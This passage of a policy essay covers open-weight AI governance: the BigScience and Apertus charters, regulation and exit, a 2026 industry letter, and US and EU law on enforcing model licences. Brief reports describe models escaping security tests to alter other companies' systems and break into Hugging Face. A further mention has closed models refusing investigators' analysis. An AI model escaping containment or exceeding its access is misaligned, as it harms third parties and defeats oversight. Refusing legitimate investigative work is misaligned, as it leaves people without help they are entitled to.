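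The rule about children has therefore never had a released model to apply to. The new committee members Huang names come from organisations such as Tencent and New York University, and none comes from the three founding companies. The founders had put the rule in an online question-and-answer post, and a new committee could easily drop or forget it. Putting the rule in the project's charter, with a set procedure for changing it, would have made that harder.

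### Apertus: a charter used in training

Apertus is a pair of fully open models from Swiss public universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. It shows how a project can train a model to follow a written standard. The smaller version matches the hypothetical non-profit's model in size and amount of training text. Both versions are released under the Apache licence, so all the project's rules concern its own conduct.

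*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes these rules in unusual detail. The project's training-data policy excludes websites whose owners use a file called robots.txt to tell AI crawlers to stay away. The team also applied owners' January 2025 preferences to copies of the web made in earlier years, so owners who objected after their pages were copied could still keep them out of the training data.

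To guide the model's behaviour, the team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles based on Swiss constitutional traditions such as neutrality, consensus and local decision-making. Article 4, for example, requires the model to refuse harmful requests, and Article 10 requires it to leave final control with humans. The team then surveyed 163 Swiss residents, about 88% of whom passed an attention check. Respondents answered whether chatbots should follow each article, using a five-point scale from "always" to "definitely not". Excluding neutral answers, agreement averaged 97.3% and was lowest, at 92.6%, for the article that bars the model from giving professional advice in fields such as medicine and law.

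The team used the charter as a marking scheme in the last stage of training, which proceeded as follows:

1. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorted prompts by whether the answer depended on a person's ideology. It matched human labels 73% of the time. This was a hard task for people too, and the human labellers were unanimous on only 52% of the items.
2. After adding prompts from other collections, the team had about 73,000 controversial prompts and 381,000 ordinary ones. A standard scoring model marked answers to the ordinary prompts.
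3. For each controversial prompt, Apertus and five other models wrote candidate answers. Qwen3-32B received the full charter, the question and one answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 9. It then compared the five best answers in pairs.
4. The team converted each score into a rank against ten answers that Apertus itself had written:

reward = (number of the ten answers that score no higher) ÷ 10

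If an answer equals or beats eight of the ten, its reward is 0.8. Training then makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward ones less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. The charter shaped the scoring of about one prompt in six. A summary of the charter also appears in the recommended system prompt, which anyone who runs the model can delete.

For its safety tests, the team also derived nine classes of risk from the charter. Since users of an open model can remove its refusals, testers disabled them before asking for help with chemical, biological and other weapons. The model gave some worrying fragments, but nothing more useful than what was easily available elsewhere. It was worse at resisting false medical claims in less common languages. The team released it anyway, partly because other open-weight models did worse on medical claims.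 Such comparisons can miss cumulative risk, and the developers both chose the standard and decided that their model had met it.

### Does a vote make the rules legitimate?

BigScience based its charter's legitimacy on "bottom-up collaboration" and gave members a right to object. Participants discussed drafts for months, experts in ethics and law revised the text, and the project adopted the final version through a questionnaire. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) explain in *BigScience* that the questionnaire reached people with no time for ethical debate, though it left less room for detail. They do not report the turnout. More than 1,200 people had registered with the project, but only 365 made contributions the organisers could trace, so even a unanimous vote of active contributors might have come from less than a third of those registered.

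Apertus held no vote on its charter. The Swiss survey could have revealed a principle that many people reject, and it found none. But respondents rated a finished text without seeing an alternative, and had to accept or reject each article as a whole. Article 7, on collective decisions, includes a preference for gradual over radical change, which is a political position. Respondents who liked the rest of the article could not object to that clause alone.

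Broad agreement on principles also does not settle hard cases. Under one article the model must refuse harmful requests, and under another it should avoid paternalism. When the two conflicted in training, Qwen3-32B's grades for the answers determined which prevailed, and the survey did not ask the public to check those grades. Hernández-Cano and colleagues plan to open the charter to wider revision. It would help to let participants judge sample answers as well as principles.

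Even a well-run vote gives authority only over the people who could take part. BigScience's members could bind themselves to a charter, but a hospital in Kenya had no say over the ban on medical use. Defenders of the licence reply that nobody has to download BLOOM, and that people who give something away may attach conditions. This argument rests on ownership, and it would be just as strong if one person had written the licence. Contractor and colleagues suggest letting people who supplied the training data, such as Wikipedia editors and programmers on GitHub, vote on the licence's terms. This would give many more people a vote, but most victims of fraud or police profiling would still not have one.

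Critics also object that sponsors or a small core make the real decisions, and the record largely supports them. FOSS Force (2024) noted that at least two of the Open Model Initiative's three founding companies had a commercial stake in generative AI. BigScience participants generally sought consensus, but Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis (2022) report in *Social Context of LLMs* that participants sometimes asked a core organiser to decide. The project had no legal entity or staff of its own. When consensus was too slow to meet a deadline, Hugging Face often supplied people to do the work, and Akiki and colleagues doubt the project would have achieved as much without them.

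A small core still makes the decisions when a project has no written rules. Someone chooses the data, trains the model to refuse some requests and publishes the weights. Written rules let outsiders see those choices and complain when the core breaks them. For example, the Apertus team published its charter and the judge's instructions, so a critic can repeat the scoring with a different judge and see which answers change.

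However, publication does not give the critic any power. A community vote would bind the hypothetical non-profit's directors only if its bylaws provided for that. Otherwise, the result would be only advice. The non-profit could also decide who may vote before anyone drafts the rules, offer competing texts, publish the turnout and require another vote for any change. None of the three projects did all of this.

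Money would still influence the project's rules. A sponsor that sells software to police forces has an interest in whether the licence bans police use. The non-profit could exclude the sponsor's representative from that vote, as many charities do when a director has a conflict of interest, but the sponsor could cut its donation the following year.

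## Public regulation and the freedom to leave it

A legislature answers to people who never contributed to a project, including those most likely to be harmed by a misused model, and a sponsor cannot repeal a statute by withdrawing its donation. Supporters of public regulation therefore see it as the remedy for private boards that make rules for everyone. Opponents reply that a hospital in Kenya had no say in BLOOM's licence and has no vote in Washington or Beijing either. They want contributors and users to remain free to leave.

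### The case for duties on developers

Voluntary rules can fail even when careful people write them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, give an example in *Beyond the Binary*. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Yet anyone could download R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which by July 2025 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But if the hypothetical non-profit withholds a risky model and a rival publishes an equivalent one, the non-profit loses its users and the public is no safer. If a legal duty bound both, the non-profit would not lose users to the rival by being cautious.

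The duty has to apply before publication because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Özcan and colleagues add that people who retrain a model for a harmless purpose may weaken its refusals without noticing. They concede that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warn that waiting for clear evidence could be harmful. They establish that a mistake would be permanent, but not how likely it is or how much harm it would do. Publishing a chemistry textbook is also irreversible. A regulator would still need to test what each model can do.

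MacCarthy (2026) relies instead on foreseeable harm. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, he argues that even ordinary use of AI models carries likely and foreseeable risks, and that a developer should have to reduce them whether or not it makes the separate business decision to publish the weights. He was objecting to the apparent exclusion of open-weight models from the US government's voluntary safety reviews.

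His best example is Meta. During a security test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer version, and it would be strange if that plan excused it from checking whether the fault remains. The check matters more for an open model, because Meta can still correct a closed one after release.

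Many critics say that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning (further training) or distillation (training another model on the closed model's answers). This reply is incomplete because the developer of a closed model can watch for customers who do this and close their accounts. It would be better to test the open model with its refusals disabled, as the Apertus team did for weapons, and to judge the release by what a malicious user would have.

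Developers also differ widely in how much care they take voluntarily. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cites a US government test in which one DeepSeek model agreed to every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. A legal duty could bring careless developers up to the standard of more careful ones, if the law could reach them.

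### Release in tiers

A legislature can set different rules for different models. Özcan and colleagues propose that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Many existing models could stay open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would let only vetted researchers download it, much as UK Biobank shares health data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they never handle the weights. There may be no safe way to allow open access to some future models, and Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world might then go without them.

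Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and test methods with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. A developer could then present a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that its model meets the standard. The paper does not propose numerical thresholds, and its own example shows how hard it would be to agree on them. Reports on AI and biological weapons by the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND both found that making such a weapon still took considerable expertise. But the National Academies examined specialised design tools and were fairly reassuring, while RAND examined general-purpose language models and warned that they were fast approaching expert level. Regulators might have set very different thresholds depending on which report they had read.

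Vetted downloads also fail in practice if even one recipient leaks the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. A sandbox avoids this problem, but researchers who use one need the developer's continued permission, and many of them use open models to avoid depending on it.

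A tiered system would probably change little for the hypothetical non-profit at first. Its training run used about one-fourteenth of the computing power at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, so its model would very likely be allowed to stay open. The non-profit would object instead to the authority it had accepted, because whoever sets the thresholds can lower them.

A government can also design tiers for its own advantage. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that China is moving towards allowing free release of basic models, requiring security review for the most advanced ones, and confining the most sensitive ones to domestic use. The last tier would keep models from foreigners without making them safer for people in China.

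### The case for a way out

Supporters of the freedom to leave believe that no single government should be able to stop work that people in many countries share. They value the ability to fork a project or move its foundation, even if nobody ever does either. The economist Albert Hirschman explained why in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a failing organisation can complain or leave, and managers listen more carefully to complaints from people who could leave. Most of the hypothetical project's foreign contributors cannot vote in American elections, so nearly all their influence over American policy comes from the threat to leave. An official who expects a broad order to drive the project and its engineers abroad has a reason to write a narrower one.

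Hirschman also warned that the members who care most about quality tend to leave first, so the organisation loses its best critics. If the contributors most worried about safety fork the project, fewer people remain in the original to object. Exit also works equally well against good and bad rules, since a foundation could threaten to move to escape either censorship or a sensible test for biological risks.

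The desire for national self-reliance also gives governments and companies a reason to want a way out of foreign regulation. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models because of their hacking abilities, then soon lifted them. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT licence the day after the controls were imposed and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, the city of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on one from Alibaba. Japan's Sakana AI promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The controls made independence from Washington a selling point, but they did not lead to the creation of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai can hardly have trained overnight.

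The countries with the most reason to worry have few alternatives. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites figures showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. Only 30 countries host a public cloud region with specialised AI chips. A country without such chips cannot train a large model, but it can download a small one and adapt it on ordinary servers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but several acting together could keep a real choice.

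Being able to download a model provides only part of that independence. In October 2026 China announced draft export controls. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* interprets the draft as a sign of a possible shift in China's long support for open-weight models. *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, by Fedasiuk (2026), predicts that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) sees less immediate danger, but takes the draft as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply when it chooses. A second article in Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised equipment Chinese companies used to build telephone networks abroad. Ethiopia accepted such equipment and then needed years, and a rival Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power.

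A user who has downloaded a model can keep running it regardless of what the Chinese government decides, but cannot build its successor from the weights alone. Self-reliance is therefore a better argument for fully open projects like Apertus than for depending on weights released by a foreign company.

Gomes also argues that government restrictions on open models may displace risk. If governments offer no alternative, he expects people to obtain models through informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI, and the danger might be no smaller. He cites a smuggling ring that moved at least $160 million of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had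 evidence that staff were using forbidden public AI tools.

This evidence makes displacement plausible but does not measure it for open models. The smuggling case concerns chips, and most of the forbidden tools in offices were probably closed chatbots. A restriction can also reduce total use even if it leads some people to hide theirs, and neither figure includes the people who gave up when access became harder.

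Gomes still wants governments to regulate models, using controls built into AI chips. A chip would keep a signed record of large training runs and report regularly to an authority, and it would lose some of its functions if it failed to report. The most capable models would run only as approved copies on approved hardware. That last rule is hard to reconcile with open weights, which anyone may copy. The rule would also apply to a fork in any country that used the new chips, so supporters of exit have good reason to reject Gomes's proposal even if they accept his account of the problem.

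### The industry letter

Supporters of the two positions argued publicly in the summer of 2026. On 16 July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that came close to the strongest American systems. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* describes what followed. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Moonshot had denied distillation the day before. Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump the same day to oppose a ban on Chinese open-weight models.

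Larger companies followed with a letter dated 24 July, which Microsoft (2026) hosts under the title *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It does not mention China or Moonshot. Its signatories ask policymakers to:

- give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power
- invest in shared datasets, tools and tests
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models
- deal with unlawful distillation through targeted measures and leave the ordinary technique alone.

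The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find faults in an open model that a closed developer would miss. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is their clearest disagreement with Özcan and colleagues, who want developers to demonstrate safety before anyone is harmed.

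The letter began with 25 names and had 77 by 28 July. The August version lists 273, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and OpenClaw. Amazon was missing in July but had signed by August. Of the eight companies that took the Agentic AI Foundation's Platinum seats, all but Anthropic and Bloomberg signed. The Open Source Initiative and the Free Software Foundation are not on the list either.

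Many of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells chips used to run open models, and Meta and Mistral publish such models. That does not make their arguments wrong, but the letter offers little evidence for its claims about safety.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals and would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. He instead proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubted that wide access always favours defenders, because someone with a capable model might quickly turn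 a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine campaign takes years. Anthropic has commercial interests too, since it sells access to closed models and says that others have distilled them.

### A ban and a duty are different things

There was little disagreement about a ban, although some news coverage presented the letter as a contest between supporters and opponents of open models.

| Source | Ban on open-weight models as a category | Legal duty to test before release | Consequence if a model fails |
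|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (the industry letter) | Opposes it | Takes no position | Takes no position |
| Anthropic | Opposes it | For all sufficiently capable models | Does not specify one |
| MacCarthy | Opposes it | For open and closed models alike | The state bans that model |
| Özcan and colleagues | Prefer tiers | Risk assessment against common standards | Vetted access, sandbox access or no release |

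A signatory of the letter could therefore accept a duty to test without contradicting anything it signed. Deciding what happens after a bad result is harder. MacCarthy acknowledges that a review without power to block a release would be ineffective, so his version of the duty amounts to a ban on individual models that fail. Amodei leaves open whether a model that fails could be released, but if developers could release it regardless of the results, their only duty would be to collect information.

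A badly designed duty could still work as a general ban. The hypothetical non-profit can test a model, publish the results and wait for a decision, but it cannot monitor everyone who runs the weights or withdraw them later. A law that required monitoring or withdrawal would in effect forbid open release. High compliance costs could do the same. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules which penalise open models would favour a few closed developers, who might then shape further rules to keep out competitors. The exemption Amodei supports for less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would protect the non-profit for now.

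Safety duties are also compatible with forks. The law could require one test before a model's weights are first published and let anyone build on weights that had passed. A fork would need a new test only if its developers made the model substantially more capable. But "substantially" would be hard to define, since a little retraining can remove a model's refusals without adding to its knowledge.

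### What each side says to the other

The best reply to the argument from exit is that a project can leave a country without removing the risk it poses there. An emigrant no longer drives on the old country's roads, but a project that moves abroad still publishes to the same internet, and a fraudster in Ohio can download its next model as easily as the last. People in Ohio still face the danger but no longer have a say in the rules that govern the project. On this view, the freedom to leave lets a few hundred contributors veto the decisions of a legislature that millions elected.

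Supporters of exit answer that a government with the power to stop dangerous releases can also stop inconvenient ones. The American officials who suggested restricting Chinese models in July were responding to alleged distillation, not to a safety test. China's proposed tiers would serve national advantage as well as safety. A ban can also take tools from people who need them. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's closed models refused to do much of the analysis for the site's investigators. The investigators worked out what had happened with help from GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

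An agreement between several governments would partly answer both objections. No single state could stop a project for its own purposes, and a project could not escape a safety rule by crossing one border. MacCarthy and Amodei both think that the United States and China could cooperate on narrow dangers such as biological weapons, and Gomes wants an international body with functions like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A supporter of exit who objects only to control by one government should find this acceptable. Someone who still objects is defending the freedom to publish without any public limit, which is much harder to justify for a model that could help start a pandemic.

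### The facts in dispute

The two sides still disagree about how much danger an open release adds. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 paper on technical safeguards, reports that open models are consistently 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones and describes the added risk as unclear. That delay helps regulators because, if a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, governments and software companies have some months to prepare before it appears in a model anyone can download. The case for a duty to test becomes stronger as the gap closes, and in July one independent index put Kimi K3 only about three points behind the strongest closed model.

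The two sides also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from wide access, and the answer probably differs by field. Hugging Face's experience supports wide access in computer security, where defenders can often repair a fault within days. It doesn't support wide access in biology, where Amodei's worry about slow defences seems well founded. A single policy for both fields would be too strict for computer security or too lax for biology.

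People disagree about how far a ban would reduce access. The commentator Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says that weights spread around the world within minutes and that a US ban would stop only lawful users. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child abuse images despite imperfect enforcement, and that most people get models from hosting sites and cloud companies that American law can reach. Both can be right, depending on the harm. Fraud grows with the number of people who have a good tool, so a ban that deterred nine users in ten would prevent a lot of it. The same ban might not prevent a biological attack, which might need only one malicious user with a copy.

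A model's size also affects how easily a government can regulate its use. The published files of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, nearly a hundred times as much as the hypothetical non-profit's model. Few people could run K3 at home, so most would have to rent computers from a company that a government can regulate. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls at chokepoints of this kind can still work after developers have lost control of the weights. But this chokepoint may not last. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. If that trend continues, models with abilities that now require a data centre will run on a personal computer, and regulators will have little chance to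 act after the weights are public.

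## Whether courts will enforce a usage policy

Once a foundation has published a model's weights, copies are on computers that neither it nor a regulator controls. The foundation still has the usage policy that came with the model. If someone breaks that policy, the hypothetical Delaware non-profit could bring four main kinds of claim.

| Claim | What the non-profit must prove | Who can sue | What a court can order |
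|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The work has a valid copyright, and the defendant copied or distributed it without permission | The owner or an exclusive licensee | An end to the copying; damages or the infringer's profits |
| Contract | The defendant agreed to the terms and broke them, causing harm | A party to the contract, and sometimes an outsider it was meant to benefit | Usually compensation; an order to keep the promise if money is inadequate |
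| EU database right | Someone invested substantially in collecting, checking or presenting the contents, and the defendant took a substantial part | A maker with close enough ties to the EU | An end to the taking; damages |
| Trademark | The defendant trades under a name that is likely to confuse customers | The trademark's owner | An end to the use of the name; damages or profits |

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, reported that they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms on a model. They expect most such claims to fail. No such suit has come to light since, so predictions rest on cases about other subjects, including model trains, song lyrics and a television.

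### Do weights have an author?

American copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office said it would not register material that a machine produced without creative input from a person. It compared someone who writes a prompt to a customer instructing an artist. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the human-author requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case in which a man had named his machine as the only author of a picture.

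Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to weights. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers, and nobody chooses 0.1 over 0.2 for any of them. A team that wants its model to express certain political views collects suitable examples and trains the model on them until its answers change. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning an input into an output. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation holds a similar view.

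American courts have protected compiled software since the 1980s, even though it consists of ones and zeros that no person wrote and few could read. Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from model weights because a compiler translates a text with a human author, while training has no such text to translate. Their argument is convincing for a model trained on a filtered copy of the web. It is less convincing for the last stage of training if a team has written thousands of sample answers by hand, although an algorithm still determines how each answer changes the weights.

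A developer might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. The US Supreme Court held in 1991 that a compilation needs some creativity to be copyrighted, which an alphabetical telephone directory lacks. Henderson and Lemley doubt that automatic filtering of web pages is creative enough. A more careful selection might qualify, but the copyright would cover the dataset, and a model rarely resembles its dataset closely enough to count as a copy of it.

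Models memorise some passages from their training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that Stability AI's image model did not store copies of the pictures it was trained on. The Munich ruling does not help developers enforce their own terms, because other people owned the lyrics.

The software that runs a model usually does have human authors, but users can replace it, since many free programs load the same weights.

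Copyright in model weights may vary by country. British law has long treated the person who makes the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, though the government has consulted on repealing that rule. A foundation could therefore conceivably own the copyright in its weights in the United Kingdom but not in the United States.

If the project proved that its weights have human authors, it would also have to identify them. In the hypothetical project, they might be the contributors in several countries who chose the data and ran the training. Unless they were employees, the non-profit would need signed transfers from them before it could sue as owner. If they owned the weights jointly, American law would let any one of them give an outsider non-exclusive permission to use the model, even for a purpose the others had voted to ban. A project that hopes to rely on copyright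 should collect signed transfers before it trains the model.

### Conditions and mere promises

Even if a court recognised copyright in the weights, breaking the licence would not always infringe that copyright. Some licence terms are conditions, which limit the permission to copy, so someone who copies the work without meeting them is copying without permission. Others are promises, which lawyers call covenants, and breaking one is only a breach of contract because the permission stays in place.

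*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned software for model railways. Robert Jacobsen ran an open-source project whose licence let people distribute modified versions "provided that" they credited the authors and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the project's files into a commercial product and left out this information. The trial judge thought Katzer had at most broken a contract. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed and held that the terms were conditions. It added that people who give software away can still have economic interests in how others distribute it. The parties settled in 2010, and Katzer agreed to pay $100,000.

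In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that players who broke a ban in a game's licence did not infringe copyright. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically. Blizzard, the game's publisher, banned such programs in its terms and argued that players who used Glider infringed its copyright, because a computer copies the game into memory whenever someone plays. The court reasoned that the ban was only a promise and that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the breach involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. Otherwise, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement by banning it in the licence. Blizzard still won part of the case under a separate law on bypassing technical protections.

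A behavioural-use licence contains both kinds of term. The duty to pass on the restrictions applies when someone distributes the model, so it resembles the attribution terms in *Jacobsen*. A ban on medical use looks more like the ban on Glider. A hospital that runs the model on laboratory results makes the same copy in its computer's memory as a school that runs it on essays, and the licensor objects only to what the hospital does with the answers. The drafters could write "provided that" before every prohibition, but under *MDY* that wording alone would not make a breach copyright infringement.

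The non-profit would have to apply to register the weights before suing, and the available damages are modest. If it had registered the weights in time, it could choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for the work, or up to $150,000 for wilful infringement. The upper limit is less than a sixth of the $1 million it spent on computing power. A court order to stop the infringement (an injunction) would be worth more than the damages.

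### Who agreed to the terms?

A contract can restrict the use of something nobody owns if the user agreed to the contract. According to Henderson and Lemley, most American courts enforce a website's terms if the site gave visitors reasonably visible notice of them. Meta more than meets this standard by asking people to accept its terms before they download Llama from the official page.

People often re-upload open models, sometimes with the licence altered or missing. Someone who downloads such a copy has not agreed to the original licence, and a contract binds only those who agree to it. With ordinary open-source software, the licensor can argue that anyone who copied the program without accepting the licence infringed the copyright. If model weights have no copyright, someone who never agreed to the licence does not need it to copy them and can ignore its terms.

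A foundation that gives its model away may struggle to show a financial loss when a user breaks the usage policy, even if that user clicked "accept". It would do better to ask the court for an injunction ordering the user to comply. Judges are often willing to grant one when someone has promised not to do a particular thing and money would not repair the damage.

Laws against hacking do not help developers of open models enforce a usage policy. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that people who may lawfully access information on a computer do not commit an offence merely by using that information for a forbidden purpose. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs them on their own computer, and Henderson and Lemley think it would be a stretch to call removing the model's refusals hacking. Operators of closed models are better placed to use these laws. In December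 2024 Microsoft sued a group, for computer hacking among other claims, that had used stolen customer credentials to make harmful images with its Azure OpenAI service.

### An outsider sues: the Vizio case

Most foundations have little money for lawsuits, so it matters whether anyone else can enforce a licence. The case to watch concerns the GNU General Public License, version 2, which requires companies that distribute covered programs to make the source code available. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a New York non-profit, bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found covered programs on it. It asked Vizio for the source code, considered the answers inadequate, and sued in California in October 2021.

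The law firm Baker Botts explains in *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* that the case is unusual because the Conservancy sued as a customer, not as the software's creator. The Conservancy claimed to be a third-party beneficiary, an outsider whom a contract is meant to benefit and who may therefore enforce it. It asked only for the source code, not for money.

Vizio argued that federal copyright law barred the Software Freedom Conservancy's contract claim and tried to move the case to federal court. According to the Conservancy, a federal judge sent the case back to state court in 2022, agreeing that the claim had an "extra element" outside copyright. The law firm DLA Piper reports in *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) that the state court also rejected Vizio's argument in December 2023. The court did not decide whether the Conservancy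 was a third-party beneficiary.

Vizio won a narrower point two years later, when Orange County Superior Court (2025) ruled that the licence does not oblige manufacturers to help owners put modified software back on their televisions in a way that keeps the sets working properly. In *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025), the Conservancy replied that it had never made that claim. It still maintains that buyers are entitled to the scripts used to install the software.

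In February 2026 the judge sent the main dispute to trial. According to Baker Botts, the evidence about the licence's intent and scope conflicted. The Conservancy also makes a simpler argument, that a menu on the television offered the source code and a Conservancy employee accepted the offer through customer support. The two sides disagree about when this happened and who made the request. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gave the jury trial's start date as 10 August 2026. No report of a verdict has been found.

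A win for the Conservancy on its main argument would help people who want to enforce usage policies, though not automatically. In California, an outsider who sues on a contract has to show that a motivating purpose of the agreement was to benefit people like them. The GPL fits this test quite well, because one of its options is a written offer of source code to "any third party", but BLOOM's ban on use in law enforcement protects suspects without promising them anything. A drafter could add a sentence letting people harmed by a banned use sue the user, which would give the licence many more possible enforcers than one small foundation. However, that would give companies a strong reason to choose another model, and the person suing would still need a defendant who had agreed to the licence.

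### When copyright law overrides a contract

Federal copyright law can defeat a contract claim even when the defendant plainly agreed to the terms. Under a rule called pre-emption, US law bars state-law claims, including contract claims, that are equivalent to copyright claims. The rule also covers much material that copyright doesn't protect, because otherwise a company could use a standard-form contract to regain control over facts and ideas that Congress left free for everyone. A developer may therefore lose a copyright claim because model weights have no author, and then lose a contract claim because the contract's restrictions are too similar to copyright.

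Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a telephone database on disc and sold access to it online, although the licence in the box banned commercial use. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract affects only the people who make it, while copyright applies to everyone. Several other courts have followed this decision.

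The Second Circuit took a different approach in 2022, when it held that copyright law pre-empted a claim by the website Genius against Google. Genius did not own the song lyrics it displayed, but its terms forbade visitors to copy them, and it sued Google for doing so. The court reasoned that Genius was trying to control copying. A California trial judge, William Alsup, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). He stopped the social network X from using its terms against a company that collected public posts, reasoning that terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people would amount to a private copyright system. He did not extend this reasoning to contracts that sophisticated parties negotiate individually, or to privacy laws.

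Henderson and Lemley expect clauses against competition to be the hardest to enforce. Many companies forbid customers to train rival models on their models' output, which is close to what Genius tried to do. Henderson and Lemley are more hopeful about responsible-use clauses. A ban on impersonating real people protects their privacy and reputation, which copyright does not, so a court could find the necessary extra element. Specific clauses that have little to do with copying have the best chance. On this test, the ban on police use in BLOOM's licence has a better chance than the duty to pass the licence on, because that duty is about distributing copies.

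Who sues may matter too. Henderson and Lemley suspect that large developers avoid these suits partly because they train on other people's websites, often against the sites' terms, and would not want a court to strengthen such terms. Large developers would also make unsympathetic plaintiffs. A project like Apertus, which honours websites' requests not to be used for AI training, would have less to lose if a court accepted its arguments.

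### Databases and names

Since 1996 the European Union has given database makers a right that does not depend on creativity. For 15 years they can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the contents. Model weights fit the definition of a database badly, though such a right might otherwise suit a model that took a lot of money and little human authorship to produce. A database is a collection of independent items that a user can consult individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The EU's Court of Justice also held in 2004, in a case about horse-racing data, that investment in collecting existing material counts but investment in creating new data does not, and training a model creates its weights.

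A cleaned training dataset is a better candidate. But the right belongs to makers who live in the EU, or to companies formed there with a real connection to its economy, so the Delaware non-profit would not qualify. If a European partner owned the dataset, it could object to someone copying the data, but it could not control what people do with a model trained on that data.

European law may be more favorable to enforcing contracts. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled against a price-comparison site that had taken flight data from the airline Ryanair. It held that if neither copyright nor the database right protects a database, the database directive does not stop its owner from restricting use by contract, subject to national law. The user must still have agreed to the contract.

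Trademark is the most dependable claim, because the non-profit's rights in its name are the same no matter who wrote the weights. Those rights bind even people who never saw the licence, so if someone publishes a retrained model under the same name, the non-profit can ask a court to stop them. The non-profit does have to police the name, because an owner who lets anyone put a trademark on anything can eventually lose it.

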